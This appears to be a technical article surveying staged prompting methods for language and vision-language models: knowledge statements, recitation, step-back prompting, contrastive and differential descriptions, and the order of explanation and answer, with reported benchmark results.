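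In self-talk, the model asks itself clarifying questions that begin with fixed openings such as "What is the purpose of", then answers them. With GPT-2 and similar models, *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* reported gains on four of six tasks, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 37.2% to 32.4%. Crowdworkers considered only about 40% of the clarifications helpful, even among those that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some may have worked by adding words associated with the correct option.

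Liu and colleagues later used the same question openings, with GPT-3 generating the text and T5-11b as the answering model. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.89% to 45.37%. Using their own demonstrations instead of the fixed openings raised it to 47.26%, less than two points higher, so the choice of models probably explains most of the difference from the earlier failure.

However, small models can sometimes benefit from their own statements. In *TSGP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) for both stages of what they call two-stage generative prompting. The model first writes 20 statements, and the method keeps one. The researchers describe the selection as a measure of mutual information between statement and question, but the denominator in their formula is the same for every statement, so the method keeps the statement to which the model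 assigns the highest probability given the question. The model then writes up to 500 free answers without seeing the options. A separate model compares the meaning of these answers with each option, and the method chooses the closest option.

Knowledge statements alone raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 32.3% to 45.5%, and the full method reached 49.1%. By contrast, statements from the GPT-3 version of similar size did not help T5-11b. But the two experiments used different tasks, and GPT-2 XL was much weaker than T5-11b at answering questions, so it had more room to improve. The statements mattered less on OpenBookQA, where they raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.0%, while free answers without any statements reached 42.0%. Much of that improvement came from a better way of scoring the options, with help from a second trained model.

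### Recitation

Another approach is to ask the model for a whole passage instead of single facts. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence that states it, but can recite the first ten decimals and read off the last. A recited passage likewise resembles text the model saw in training, a condition the completion test for encoding also recreates.

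The prompt shows a few questions with matching passages, mostly from Wikipedia. The model recites a passage for the new question and then answers from it. The researchers repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, Google's PaLM-62B gave exactly the right answer to 20.5% of questions with a plain prompt, 23.7% with chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation. Chain of thought also used a vote over 20 attempts, so voting doesn't explain recitation's lead over it.

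One analysis examined the remaining errors of a smaller model, UL2-20B, on trivia questions. The model answered correctly about 81% of the time when the passage it had recited contained the correct answer, and about 21% of the time when the passage did not. For 21% of all questions, none of the 20 recited passages contained the answer. For another 20%, the model gave the correct answer at least once, but a different answer won the vote. Only 6% of questions failed because the model recited the correct answer but never extracted it.

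Recited passages were also far less useful than genuine ones. On Natural Questions, UL2-20B scored 10.2% without a passage, 14.2% with its own recitations and 41.0% with the correct passage from Wikipedia. For Codex, a stronger OpenAI model, the figures were 31.5%, 35.8% and 49.3%. Recitation therefore closed about an eighth of the gap between having no passage and having the correct one for UL2, and about a quarter for Codex. When a reliable document is available, supplying it works much better than asking the model to recite it from memory.

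Some questions need a chain of facts in which the second depends on the first. To find the birthplace of someone's father, for example, a model must first identify the father. Wang, Deng and Sun (2022), in *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought*, trained a small helper model to draw out one fact at a time, basing each request on the facts already recalled. On a dataset of such questions, this method answered 42.8% exactly right, compared with 24.1% for a model fine-tuned to answer directly. Unlike PREP, the method requires training data that lists the facts behind each question.

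### Step-back prompting

Step-back prompting first asks the model for a general principle or the answer to a broader question. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gas whose temperature doubles while its volume grows eightfold. The first prompt asks which physical principles are involved, and the model names the ideal gas law, which implies that the pressure drops to a quarter. For a question about which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, the first prompt asks about her education in general. A model is more likely to have seen an account of someone's education than a sentence about those particular months.

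On high-school physics questions, step-back prompting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2L from 66.4% to 73.2%, while chain of thought gave 65%. GPT-4 scored 69.4% with a plain prompt, 82.9% with chain of thought and 84.5% with step-back prompting. The test had only 151 questions, so the difference between the last two scores is two or three questions. Evidently, GPT-4 could find the relevant principles without being asked for them separately, as long as it could write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, where the principles are as simple as addition and subtraction, PaLM-2L scored 84.3% with step-back prompting and 84.4% with chain of thought.

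More than 90% of PaLM-2L's remaining physics errors arose in the second stage rather than in recalling the principle, mostly from faulty reasoning or arithmetic. When results show this pattern, improving the request for facts will help little.

### Choices in practice

None of these experiments compares Liu and colleagues' demonstrations with PREP's generic request on the same model. The generic request takes less effort, so it is easier to try first. If the model writes statements that are off the subject or just assert an answer, demonstrations like the one about penguins can show it what to write instead. One may be enough, since Zheng and colleagues found that more examples brought no further improvement in physics.

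A request tailored to the task can help some models and hurt others. On the shared-materials questions, Yu and colleagues also tried asking for the parts of each object and the material of each part, which is the information needed to answer. With two separate conversations, switching from the generic request to this one raised Command-R's score from 66% to 74% and Aya's from 67% to 71%, but lowered Phi-3's from 70% to 62%.

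Generating a single list of statements, as in PREP, takes one additional request. Liu and colleagues' procedure needs up to 20 statements, 21 scored versions of each question, and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Without those probabilities, the user can generate an answer from each statement and take a vote, as in recitation. A sensible way to choose the number of statements is to try one, five and 20 on a sample of questions and stop where accuracy levels off.

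Additional statements help only if they differ from one another. Sampling at a low temperature tends to produce near-copies, and raising the temperature produces more false statements. Sun, Wang and colleagues addressed this by sampling varied section headings and having the model write the most probable passage under each. This raised PaLM-62B's score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%, but it required fine-tuning the model to connect questions, headings and passages.

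Yu and colleagues' results favour giving the model the list in a fresh conversation rather than in the same one. With the generic request, PREP, which uses a fresh conversation, did better than copying the list into a second message of the same conversation in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tied in one. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model makes better use of information that appears to come from the user, and that repeating a list already in the conversation lowers accuracy.

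The comparison is flawed because PREP also repeats the question directly after the facts, whereas the second message in the single conversation only refers back to it. The tailored request about parts and materials avoids this problem by including the question in the second message of both versions. With that request, a fresh conversation still averaged 69%, compared with 63% for a single one. But Command-R accounted for most of the difference, gaining 14 points, while Aya gained three and Phi-3 one.

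Running the second stage in a new conversation takes little effort when a program sends the requests, and it lets the user delete false statements beforehand. The second request should contain the full question, because the new conversation doesn't include the first request. If the model was trained to reason, running the plain prompt in thinking mode is also a useful comparison, though the facts the model writes while thinking may be false too.

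## Asking first for descriptions that tell the options apart

True, relevant facts can still favour neither answer. In the toy car question from Kojima and colleagues' experiments, the model's sentences fitted "house" as well as "child's room", and it chose the wrong one. When the options are this similar, the user can instead start by asking the model for descriptions that tell them apart.

### The likelihood ratio

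The likelihood ratio measures how well a feature separates two options. It is the probability of the feature f under option A divided by its probability under option B:

LR = P(f | A) / P(f | B)

By Bayes' rule, observing the feature multiplies the odds of A against B by this ratio:

P(A | f) / P(B | f) = P(A) / P(B) × LR

Suppose a photograph shows either a raven or a crow, with even odds. Nearly every photograph of either bird shows feathers, so "has feathers" is true of ravens but has a ratio near 1 and leaves the odds even. Now suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of raven photographs and 5% of crow photographs show a wedge-shaped tail. The ratio is 12, so seeing such a tail raises the probability of a raven from 50% to 92%. Not seeing one is weaker evidence for a crow, because many raven photographs don't show the tail. The ratio is then 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the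 probability of a raven to 30%.

How well a feature identifies an option depends on which other option it is compared with. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) gives the example of a sparrow, whose brown colour distinguishes it from a goldfinch but not from a wren, which is also brown. The useful feature for telling it from a wren is its conical bill. A first-stage prompt that mentions only the sparrow doesn't specify which comparison matters.

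### Classification by description

In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick had GPT-3 write descriptions for recognising pictures it was never given. They used CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, for the second stage. One CLIP network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures from the internet made the two lists similar when the caption fits the picture. The standard way to classify a picture with CLIP is to compare it with the name of every category and choose the closest match.

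Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3, "What are useful features for distinguishing a hen in a photo?", changing the name for each category. The prompt ended with a hyphen, which usually led GPT-3 to continue with a list. CLIP then compared the picture with each item on the list, written after the category name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". The name is included because many descriptions are relative to the category, so that a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short one.

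The score of category c for picture x is

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), summed over all d in D(c)

D(c) is the list of descriptions for category c, and |D(c)| is the number of descriptions in it. Menon and Vondrick define φ(d, x) as the log probability that description d applies to picture x, and they use CLIP's similarity score for it. The category with the highest average score is the answer. Because the formula averages the scores, a description that fits every category counts as much as one that fits only the right category.

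The table shows the accuracy of the smallest version of CLIP that they tested, first with category names alone and then with descriptions.

| Pictures | Names only (%) | With descriptions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.84 | 48.94 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 58.46 | 62.97 | 4.5 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 79.31 | 83.63 | 4.3 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 79.94 | 83.46 | 3.5 |
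| Describable Textures | 41.38 | 44.26 | 2.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 37.37 | 39.90 | 2.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 51.95 | 52.57 | 0.6 |

The method gained least on birds, where fine distinctions matter most. With three larger versions of CLIP, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The likelihood ratio may explain why. ImageNet's categories range from hens to school buses, so almost any true feature has a high ratio against most of the alternatives. CUB's categories are 200 bird species, so a feature such as a beak doesn't help to tell them apart. GPT-3's prompt contains the word "distinguishing" but names only one category at a time, so it doesn't specify what to distinguish that category from. This can't be the whole explanation, because pet breeds also look alike and accuracy on them rose by 3.5 points.

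The category name alone is also a weak baseline. In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared Menon and Vondrick's descriptions with 80 hand-written caption templates, such as "a black and white photo of a" followed by the name. With a larger CLIP model on ImageNet, the templates scored 75.54% and the descriptions 75.00%, while Menon and Vondrick reported 71.58% for names alone. The templates mention no features of any category, so much of the gain over names alone may come from having more text to compare. In later experiments, random words did about as well as the descriptions.

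The descriptions sometimes supply knowledge that CLIP lacks. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures of the word game Wordle, which became popular after CLIP's training, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. None of the five were among CLIP's ten best matches for the name alone, but all five were when it used GPT-3's descriptions.

### Where the first stage goes wrong

Menon and Vondrick found several kinds of error in GPT-3's lists. The list for jackfruit included taste and smell, which may well distinguish it from other fruit but can't be seen in a photograph. A feature's usefulness depends on how likely it is to appear in the available evidence, not just on how likely the object is to have it.

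For "Vespa", GPT-3 described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. The ImageNet category contains motor scooters, and changing the name to "Vespa scooter" fixed this. For weddings, GPT-3 mostly described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. Tuxedos are common at Western weddings, but this description lowers the score of a wedding picture where the groom wears a kimono or a dashiki, a West African garment. When Menon and Vondrick added descriptions with other clothing, accuracy on a set of wedding pictures from various cultures rose significantly. They could correct the descriptions by hand because the first stage produces readable text.

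Some errors arose in the second stage. The best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two pictures of Chow Chows, a dog breed with fur of that colour. The description is correct for lions, but it does little to distinguish them from Chow Chows because golden fur is about equally likely in both.

### Customized category prompts

Pratt and colleagues call their similar method customized prompts via language models, or CuPL. In the basic version, GPT-3 responds to three requests for each category: to describe what it looks like, to describe it, and to give its identifying characteristics. It writes ten sentences per request at a high temperature, and CLIP compares the picture with the average of all the sentences. A fuller version uses two to nine requests written for each dataset.

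Pratt and colleagues used the hand-written templates as their baseline, which is harder to beat than bare names. The full version scored higher on all 15 datasets, averaging 74.80% against 73.43%. The gain was 6.5 points on textures and 1.15 on ImageNet, but only 0.63 on Birdsnap, another set of bird species.

None of these requests names the other options. GPT-3 can still mention a distinguishing feature, as in "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." The eyes separate tree frogs from the other frogs in ImageNet, but the request didn't tell GPT-3 that the alternatives were frogs. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a more specific request, for features that tell an object apart from "similar objects in its category", but the model must still work out which objects those are.

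### Naming both answers in commonsense questions

A year before these image experiments, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) put both options into the first stage in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*. A contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?" instead of just "Why P?". In one of their examples, someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins wants a sweeter snack and eats one of the two. The explanation "Peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet" shows that the answer is raisins, while an equally true statement about the size of a raisin would not help.

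People often explain such choices by contrasting the options, without being told to. When ten annotators explained their answers to 100 questions, they did this 76% of the time on Winogrande, where one of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence. On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task, they did it 64% of the time. The researchers turned common phrasings into templates such as "P are ___ while Q are ___". For each question, they inserted the two options in random order and had one model fill in the blanks. A second model, GPT2-XL, then scored each answer together with the completed explanations.

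The table shows accuracy without any training on the tasks. Self-talk, the earlier method of asking clarifying questions, serves as a comparison.

| First stage | Model that wrote it | Winogrande (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Free-form explanation | GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.9 | 63.9 |
| Self-talk | GPT2-XL | 55.1 | 69.5 |
| Contrastive explanation | T5-Large (0.77 billion) | 59.2 | 72.5 |
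| Contrastive explanation | T5-11B (11 billion) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The contrastive templates did better even when the model filling them in was half the size of GPT2-XL, so size alone does not explain their lead. Training GPT2-XL on the tasks reduced the gain to 1.7 points on Winogrande and 3.8 on PIQA.

Paranjape and colleagues also swapped the options in each finished explanation, so that raisins became salty and peanuts sweet. If the contrast decides the answer, this should cause errors. With T5-11B's explanations, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.6% on Winogrande and from 73.4% to 69.5% on PIQA. Half of the gain over using no explanation remained on Winogrande, and nearly two thirds on PIQA. Part of the reason is that many explanations were not real contrasts. Crowdworkers judged that the swap made the other answer more likely in only 67% of cases on Winogrande and 59% on PIQA.

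CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and taking one vote from each of the ten possible pairs raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.1%. One possible reason is that the templates came from Winogrande and PIQA questions. Contrasting options two at a time may also work less well for a five-way choice.

### Differential descriptions for confusable pictures

Esfandiarpoor and Bach applied the same idea to CLIP. CLIP first compares the picture with ordinary captions, and the categories with the highest scores form a shortlist. The researchers then give GPT-3.5 the shortlisted categories two at a time and ask for captions that describe the visual differences. In a typical reply, the black-footed albatross has a yellow bill and the Laysan albatross has a pink one. CLIP then uses the new captions to choose from the shortlist.

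The table compares four kinds of text on the CUB birds. The third row uses a prompt like Menon and Vondrick's with the same GPT-3.5 model, and the last row covers pairs from the full list of species.

| Text that CLIP compares with the picture | Smaller CLIP (%) | Larger CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One caption with the species name | 51.21 | 63.48 |
| 80 generic captions | 51.52 | 64.07 |
| Descriptions of one species at a time | 52.92 | 65.15 |
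| Descriptions of the differences between two species | 54.30 | 66.03 |

Descriptions of one species improved on the single caption by about 1.7 points. Naming the rival species raised the gain to 3.1 points with the smaller CLIP model and 2.6 with the larger. Over 12 datasets, differential descriptions, which tell one category from another, beat single-category ones by an average of 1.4 points with the smaller model and 2.4 with the larger. Much of the larger model's average comes from a 14-point gain on satellite images. Without those images, its average is also about 1.4 points.

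Esfandiarpoor and Bach ran another test that better isolates the effect of the contrast. They compared differential descriptions with descriptions of attributes that do not separate the categories, and added reworded copies of the latter to keep the numbers similar. The differential descriptions scored higher on all nine datasets with both versions of CLIP, though the differences were small, ranging from 0.03 to 2.55 points and about 1.4 on birds. They also found that contrasting only the five most similar categories gave most of the benefit. This reduces the number of pairs to compare from 19,900 for all 200 bird species to ten.

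A model given both options may still write descriptions that don't help tell them apart. Esfandiarpoor and Bach inspected a sample of descriptions that Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, wrote for pairs of satellite image categories. They judged 82% correct but only 19% useful for telling the pair apart. After Llama 2 was trained on GPT-3.5's descriptions of other categories, 91% of its descriptions were correct and 48% were useful, and the larger CLIP model's accuracy using them rose from 37.8% to 61.2%. Correctness changed little, so the improvement came mainly from better contrasts.

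A contrast can also be wrong. The black-footed albatross has a dark bill, so the sample reply picks a useful attribute but gives it the wrong value. Asking for differences may encourage such errors, because the prompt calls for a difference even when the model has learned none.

### Clues for and against each label

Text classification is also a choice between a few labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes clue-and-reasoning prompting, in which the model first lists clues in the text, such as keywords and tone, then reasons from them and finally gives the label. A single request covers all three steps, so this is not strictly a staged prompt.

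Given a plain prompt and the review "press the delete key", a version of GPT-3 answered "neutral", which was not one of the two labels. With clue-and-reasoning prompting, it listed "delete key" as a clue, reasoned that removing something suggests disapproval, and answered "negative". When the prompt includes solved examples, the model sorts the clues by label. If a reviewer predicts an enthusiastic but narrow audience, for example, the model lists "enthusiastic" as positive and "narrow" as negative.

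Without solved examples, average accuracy over five datasets was 90.04% with a plain prompt, 90.89% with a step-by-step cue and 91.82% with clues and reasoning. Sun and colleagues also tested prompts with 16 solved examples, removing either the clues or the reasoning from them. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 96.80% to 95.48% without the clues and to 95.72% without the reasoning. On R8, a set of news stories, it fell from 98.29% to 95.29% without the clues but only to 97.82% without the reasoning.

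Some clues do not help tell the options apart. For a story about the sale of a company, the model's clues for the topic "acquisitions" included "Reuter (news agency)". The stories in this dataset come from Reuters, so the name is just as likely to appear under every other topic.

### Attribute-first prompting

Models that accept both pictures and text can handle both stages themselves. In *Finer* (2024), Kim and Ji first asked such models for the most distinctive physical attributes visible in a picture, then added those attributes to the question about what the picture showed. On iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 species, this raised GPT-4V's accuracy at naming the exact species from 18.8% to 53.1%. Chain of thought reached 20.3%, or 24.4% with three solved examples. The 18.8% and 53.1% scores are both rounded multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test may have used as few as 64 pictures.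 Even with so few, a gain of 34 points would be too large to attribute to chance.

Two open models did not improve. LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 1.6%, and InstructBLIP fell from 3.7% to 3.0%. Kim and Ji found that such models were better at naming a species from a written description than from its picture, so the models had knowledge that they did not use when shown the picture.

The lists of attributes show the same problem. GPT-4V listed "presence of fur" and "four-legged stance" among the useful features when given a photograph of an Affenpinscher, a small dog, but a rough, shaggy coat and a monkey-like facial expression when given only the breed's name. The comparison is not quite even, because the request with the photograph gave only a broader category, but it suggests that a model recalls distinguishing features better from the names of the options than from the picture.

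Kim and Ji also trained LLaVA-1.5 to write attributes before its answer and tested it on datasets not used in the training. On dog breeds, it scored 36.3%, compared with 22.9% after training to answer directly. On two bird datasets, writing attributes first made little difference. The model scored 20.7% on CUB, compared with 21.1% after direct training, and 13.7% on NABirds, compared with 12.6%.

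### Tests on newer multimodal models

Newer models still have difficulty with close distinctions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports weaker recognition at fine levels and uneven performance across attributes. Writing more text first does not reliably help. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) added a chain-of-thought prompt to five open models. Average accuracy on aircraft, flowers, cars and pets fell by 2 to 6 points for all five, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 51.1% to 36.3% on flowers. On pets alone, however, all five improved by 2 to 10 points. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to reason at different lengths, and longer reasoning gave lower accuracy. They did not test asking models to contrast named options.

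Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did use such contrasts in *From Glance to Focus*. Choosing from all 200 CUB species, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 40.7% of the birds and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 44.9%. Menon and Vondrick's method scored 57.8% in the same comparison, though most of that is due to CLIP, which reached 55.0% without descriptions.

Their own method first shortens the list of species, then adds a brief description of each remaining one. If the model is still uncertain, it receives detailed notes on the species it seems to be confusing. The notes contain a checklist for each species and comparisons with species the model had mistaken it for. The model wrote the notes beforehand with the help of four labelled photographs per species, so they draw on those photographs as well as recalled knowledge.

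Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on birds rose from 40.7% to 65.0% with the full method and a CLIP-based shortlist. Most of this gain came before the detailed notes were added. The model was uncertain about 56% of the photographs, and the notes raised accuracy on those from 37.4% to 47.1%, adding about 5.5 points overall. The notes added about 2.7 points on flowers. Giving notes on every shortlisted species, instead of only those the model confused, lowered accuracy on the uncertain photographs by 2.4 points for flowers and 0.4 for birds. Yang and colleagues also found that supplying all the descriptions, checklists and comparisons at once did worse than adding details only where needed.

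Training a model to compare candidates has had mixed results. The training examples for *Fine-R1* (2026) list up to four candidate subcategories and compare them before giving a prediction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the trained model scored 46.9% on birds, six points above the Qwen model it was built on. But accuracy fell from 62.1% to 49.8% on textures, which were not part of its training.

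These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for the largest commercial models. They also did not compare asking about one option with asking about both while keeping everything else the same. The best evidence for naming the competing option in the request is still Esfandiarpoor and Bach's work with CLIP.

### A worked pair of prompts

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a common raven or an American crow. A first-stage request that names one option could read:

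> List the visual features that help to identify a common raven in a photograph.

A likely reply would mention glossy black feathers, a strong black bill and a wedge-shaped tail. All of this is true of ravens, but only the tail is much help against a crow. A request that names both options could read:

> A photograph shows either a common raven or an American crow. List visible features that differ between the two, and describe how each feature looks on each bird. Leave out anything the two birds share and any difference you are not sure of.

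The table shows how some possible items compare. The probabilities that a photograph shows each feature are invented for illustration.

| Description | Raven | Crow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy black feathers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Strong black bill | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Shaggy throat feathers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Wedge-shaped tail | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

The second request should not produce the first two items. It is for the differences between a raven and a crow, because asking why the bird is a raven rather than a crow would already favour one answer. It also covers the crow's side of each difference, such as a smooth throat and a fan-shaped tail, so that the list describes both birds equally fully.

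Kim and Ji's results suggest making this first request without the photograph, so that the model works from the names. In the second request, the user supplies the photograph, the list and both options, and asks the model to check which listed features are visible before it chooses. If there are many options, a plain prompt can first narrow them to the few the model tends to confuse. A contrast can be wrong, so the list is worth checking against a field guide before using it on many photographs.

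## Asking for an explanation before or after the answer

People often ask a model for its answer first and its explanation later. Asking for the explanation first may produce nearly the same sentences, but an explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it before answering. Likewise, facts and distinguishing descriptions help only if they come before the answer.

### Why the order matters

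Most language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the explanation e comes first, it works like a knowledge statement, and the model samples its answer a from p(a | q, e), where q is the prompt. If the answer comes first, the model samples

a from p(a | q), then e from p(e | q, a)

When a model answers first, it has not yet written the explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the answer. A wrong answer can lead to a false explanation, because the explanation depends on the answer.

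Asking for an explanation after the answer can still affect the answer, because the request and any solved examples are part of q. If the user asks for a final answer after the explanation, the model samples a new one from p(a′ | q, a, e). The new answer can use the explanation, but the old answer is still in the text and may also influence the new one.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gives an example of a model changing its answer as it explains. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working under a long prompt for job interview practice, had to say whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Its reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the situation in steps, noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. A program that reads only the first line would record the wrong answer. Two versions of the long prompt produced 0 and 6 correct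 answers out of 20, while a short prompt produced 20 out of 20. Jo blames the long prompt's poor results on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", but the prompts differed in many other ways, and Jo tested only this one question.

### Tests of both orders

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their usual prompt contains solved examples in which the reasoning precedes the answer. To test whether such examples help just by making relevant knowledge easier to access, they moved the reasoning after the answer in one version. The examples still included the reasoning, but the model had to answer each new question before writing its own. The table shows the accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

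| Task | Answer only (%) | Reasoning after answer (%) | Reasoning before answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MAWPS (simpler word problems) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Date understanding | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Tracking coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

Reasoning after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. The sports task is the closest to a test of recall. One question is whether it is plausible that Joao Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. Answering requires knowing that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship is an American football game. Accuracy rose by 26 points when the model wrote such facts before the answer and by 3.5 when it wrote them afterwards, which is little more than the variation from reordering the examples.

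Wei and colleagues conclude that the reasoning does more than activate knowledge. Their test supports only the narrower claim that reading reasoning in the examples was not enough to bring out the knowledge needed for a new question. Writing out facts could still help the model's recall, but in this test the model wrote them after its answer, too late to help.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found a less uniform pattern. They tested four models on three sets of 250 questions, with 6 to 32 solved examples in the prompt. In the first set, which is synthetic, the model reads statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and says who hangs out with a student. The second is a harder version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added. In the third, E-SNLI, the model decides whether one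 sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table covers the two strongest models, both versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Questions | Answer only (%) | Explanation before answer (%) | Explanation after answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Synthetic | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT | HotpotQA, harder version | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
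| InstructGPT | E-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Synthetic | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | HotpotQA, harder version | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | E-SNLI | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Across all four models, explaining first beat explaining afterwards in seven of twelve comparisons. It did better in all three comparisons with text-davinci-002, the strongest model, but on E-SNLI, InstructGPT scored 15 points lower when it explained first than when it gave only the answer. Results also varied by several points with the choice of examples, so the smaller differences mean little.

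On the synthetic questions, text-davinci-002 gained nine points even when it gave its explanation after the answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot affect the answer, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the solved examples. Those explanations can therefore sometimes help by themselves, although they did not in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

Ye and Durrett also checked whether each explanation was true to the passage and whether it supported the answer. On the synthetic questions, InstructGPT's explanations supported its answer 95.2% of the time when they came after the answer and 64.8% when they came before it. But only 51.6% of the explanations written after the answer were true to the passage, compared with 72.8% of those written before it. The other three models showed the same pattern on these questions. Once a model has answered, it tends to write an explanation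 that fits the answer, whether or not the explanation is true.

### Wrong answers followed by false justifications

A model can give a false justification even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose these tasks because justifying a wrong answer would require a specific false claim, such as a factorisation of a prime number.

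ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and they always justified their wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the claims from each justification and asked the same model about them in a new session. On average over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately whether this was Hale's alma mater, it answered no and named Bowdoin College.

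Recognising a false claim always meant answering "No", so a model that tends to say "No" would score well on these checks. On prime numbers, this bias could explain both the wrong first answer, which was also "No", and the later recognition of the false claim. It cannot by itself explain the results on senators and flights, where the models first answered "Yes". Checks on true claims would have helped to show how much the models knew.

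Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, though their reasoning also sometimes contained false statements.

### Results on newer models

Order still has a large effect in newer models that write one token at a time. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the result of a formula using them. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, scored 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank text of fixed length and fills in the positions it is most confident about first, wherever they are. Its accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer was placed first. LLaDA settled its answer after about 10 of 256 steps with the easiest formula and about 203 with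 the hardest, so on hard formulas it had often filled in much of the reasoning before settling the answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that diffusion models can also settle an answer too early, and that delaying it can raise accuracy. The effect of order depends on when a model commits to its answer, which in a model that writes one token at a time is determined by where the answer appears in the text.

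Software can impose the wrong order by accident, because many programs require replies in a fixed format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems with chain of thought. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote no reasoning and solved 10%. With a looser format, which required valid JSON but no particular fields, it solved 51%, not significantly fewer than with chain of thought.

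Whether the explanation comes before or after the answer should matter less in thinking mode, because the model has already written intermediate text before it starts its visible reply. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) suggests this is why asking for reasoning first did not improve judgments about drawings of networks. However, the reported comparison used Qwen2.5, which does not normally reason before its reply, so written steps may just do little to help with this task.

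Newer models also have trouble correcting their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap in the open models, so they often had the knowledge to correct the error.

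The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of their own errors when these appeared in the user's message, compared with 67% and 87% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues picked tasks with easily checked claims and asked about each claim separately. We should therefore not expect high recognition rates for ordinary mistakes.

### Checking a later explanation claim by claim

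An explanation that comes too late to improve the answer can still be useful for testing it. The user splits it into claims and asks the model about each one in a new conversation. If the model rejects a claim that it used to support its answer, it may have relevant knowledge that the answer did not use. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples with GPT-4 shows how this works:

1. The user asks whether 9791 is a prime number. GPT-4 says no and adds that 9791 is 13 × 751.
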